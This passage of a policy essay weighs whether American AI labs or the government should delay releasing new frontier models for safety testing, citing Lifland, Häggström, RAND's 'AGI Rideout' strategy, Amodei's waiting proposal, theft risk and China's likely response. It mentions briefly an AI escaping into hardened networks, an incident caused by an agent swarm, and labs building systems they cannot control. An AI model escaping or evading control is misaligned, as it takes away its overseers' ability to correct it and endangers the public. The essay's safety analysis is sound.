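| 90 days | About 2 months | About 5 months | No estimate |

The first two columns come from Lifland, who gives about 2 months for the first and 3.5 to 5 months for the second across the whole 60-to-90-day range. The table assigns 3.5 months to 60 days and 5 months to 90 days. Both sets of estimates rely on the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is large.

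The wait applies to each new model, so it delays superintelligence by more than the length of one wait. But a laboratory can continue its research with the previous model, which is only slightly worse, so the total delay stays well below a year. Postponing pretraining achieves even less because other research continues. Lifland's model estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement delays superintelligence by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

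The statistician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, reaches a similar conclusion with simpler arithmetic. If six more generations of models separate the start of full self-improvement from the point of no return, six waits of 14 days add 84 days, assuming no progress during the waits. Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, but after the new essay, slowing to 85 seemed a fairer comparison.

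Even a short delay uses up a large part of a small lead. Parekh reports Amodei saying that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If they all waited 60 days and China did not slow down, they would lose four months, between a third and two thirds of that lead.

### RAND's "AGI Rideout" strategy

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, written for RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that an all-out race is dangerous when states expect the first to build AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They propose that the United States make its AI industry and infrastructure more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it. They model this strategy on the Cold War developments that made the nuclear rivalry more stable.

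The strategy is closer to minimum deterrence than to a race, because it aims to make coming second survivable. In the worked example, that means a higher d. If better defences raised d from 0.3 to 0.6, a six-month delay would be worth 0.704, compared with 0.644 for no delay. The benefit of waiting would double from 0.03 to 0.06, because the state would lose less if it were overtaken.

Resilience alone would protect a country less against its own AI. Hardened networks might contain a small escape by an AI, but a state that followed the Rideout strategy without slowing down would still have to align each model at full speed. The strategy is therefore most useful when combined with a delay, though Frelinger and Mueller do not propose one.

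### Will a leader spend its lead on safety?

In *Three Points on AI Safety*, the economics blogger Decker (2026) argues that companies need a lead and some market power to take costly precautions, and that if the leaders stopped now, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. An AI company sponsored the post, though Decker says this did not affect the views in it.

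Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, defends a similar fallback called "plan C". The more careful companies would build dangerous AI as far ahead of everyone else as possible, then work on its safety, releasing it only when less careful rivals were about to overtake them. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin objects that this amounts to the same policy as open nationalism about AI, because in both, people who believe they are the good side speed up now and promise to do the necessary good things later.

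The record so far, including OpenAI's treatment of its superalignment team, gives some reason to doubt such promises. Anthropic has done more, but its 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the minimum Amodei recommends for everyone. The Straits Times describes the difference as a sign of pressure on laboratories to satisfy investors, and Anthropic went public only in November. Häggström rejects waiting for competitors to act, arguing that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it.

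Another danger is that building the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's attempt to lead on safety also encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence. Amodei admits that being ahead has this effect, but says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, and that competitors copy its good practices. Those sacrifices are evidence of good intentions, but they don't show that the company would stop for six months when a stronger model was within reach.

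Alexander is also less enthusiastic about speed than plan C suggests, because that plan is for when two preferred options fail. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander as ranking a mutual pause that includes governments first and a pause among the most safety-minded companies second.

A waiting period required by law would be more reliable than a company's promise because it would start automatically and bind competitors too. Embedded evaluators could report a company that cheated. But neither the law nor the evaluators would stop a government from waiving the rule in a crisis, when the temptation to use the new model would be greatest.

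### Is the lead large and secure enough?

Elliot Leavy (2026) titled his objection *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Lifland criticises the plan from the other side, arguing that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than the American lead.

Slowing down can be worthwhile even when the lead is too short to make AI safe. In the example, a six-month delay reduces the risk only to 20%, which is still terrible, but the delay is worthwhile as long as the chance of winning stays above about 65%. If that chance fell to 60%, the value of waiting would be 0.576, and the state would do better not to wait. The chance of winning after a delay depends mainly on how quickly the rival can close the gap, and the two-year lead that made Aschenbrenner's plan comfortable does not exist.

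If a rival relies on copying, the leader could lose less of its lead by waiting. *America First*, an essay on coordination between American laboratories, suggests that slowing their progress would probably slow open models elsewhere too, though it calls this speculative. If that halved the drop in the chance of winning caused by the six-month delay, leaving the chance at 75%, the value of waiting would rise to 0.66. Part of the essay's case concerns withholding new capabilities from the public while internal progress continues. That may protect the lead, but it gives researchers no extra time before the laboratory builds something it cannot control.

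Losing the lead briefly may matter less than race advocates fear. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* disputes Anthropic's claim that a government could put new AI abilities into military use within weeks. It cites historical research on more than ten general-purpose technologies, including electricity, that all took a long time to spread through economies and armed forces. AI could spread faster because software is easier to distribute than power stations, but an army still has to test new weapons and train people to use them.

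Theft could make slowing down pointless. The *Summary of Situational Awareness* reports Aschenbrenner's view that American safety efforts will be mostly irrelevant if others steal an AGI's weights. A thief could use the model immediately, while its developers were still testing it.

Suppose theft during the delay would return the risk of losing control to 30% and cut the chance of winning to 50%. The value would then be only 0.455. If a state that did not delay faced no risk of theft, a 17% chance of theft during the delay would cancel the benefit of waiting.

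However, a laboratory can use the delay to improve its security. Anthropic says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems during its recent slowdown. The number alone doesn't show how serious they were, or whether a well-equipped foreign intelligence service could still get in.

### What would researchers do with the time?

Extra time helps only if researchers know how to use it. In the example, a six-month delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk from 30% to below about 24%. If researchers reduced the risk only to 26%, the improvement would not justify giving up part of the state's lead.

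Current models give researchers more to study than those of 2023 did, and a waiting period gives safety teams the newest model before anyone uses it to build the next. But some problems take much longer than 14 days to appear. annawang says short tests may miss problems involving swarms of agents, long tasks and models with memory, and proposes lengthening the wait as models become more capable. A swarm caused the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, so the short wait is a serious limitation of Anthropic's version.

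Lifland doubts that researchers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with help from AI. If he is right, researchers could use a short delay to find faults in particular models without solving the general problem. The delay would still lower the risk if those faults were likely to cause the disaster, but nobody knows how much of the danger comes from faults that a few months of testing would reveal.

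A government could therefore take the delay in stages. It could decide beforehand which tests a model must pass, review the results every month or two, and continue the delay only while researchers were still finding and fixing important problems. The results would also help it estimate p. If the tests revealed problems that nobody could fix, the government would have a reason to stop development altogether, even if little of its lead remained.

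### Would seeking a lead provoke the rival?

Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. If China responded with a national project, more theft or sabotage, a state that raced ahead to gain time for safety work could end up with less time than it had at the start.

Some supporters of export controls answer that a lead gives the United States bargaining power, because China has more reason to accept a joint slowdown if it expects to lose a race than if the two sides are level. This is plausible while China can still hope for tolerable terms. But if China expects the United States to use its lead to dominate it, a larger lead also makes sabotage more attractive.

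The timing of the leader's offer also matters. A state that races ahead and then discovers that it can't safely continue would have to ask for cooperation after years of trying to leave its rival behind. Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume, but only as fast as it had to to avoid losing, while trying to slow China down.
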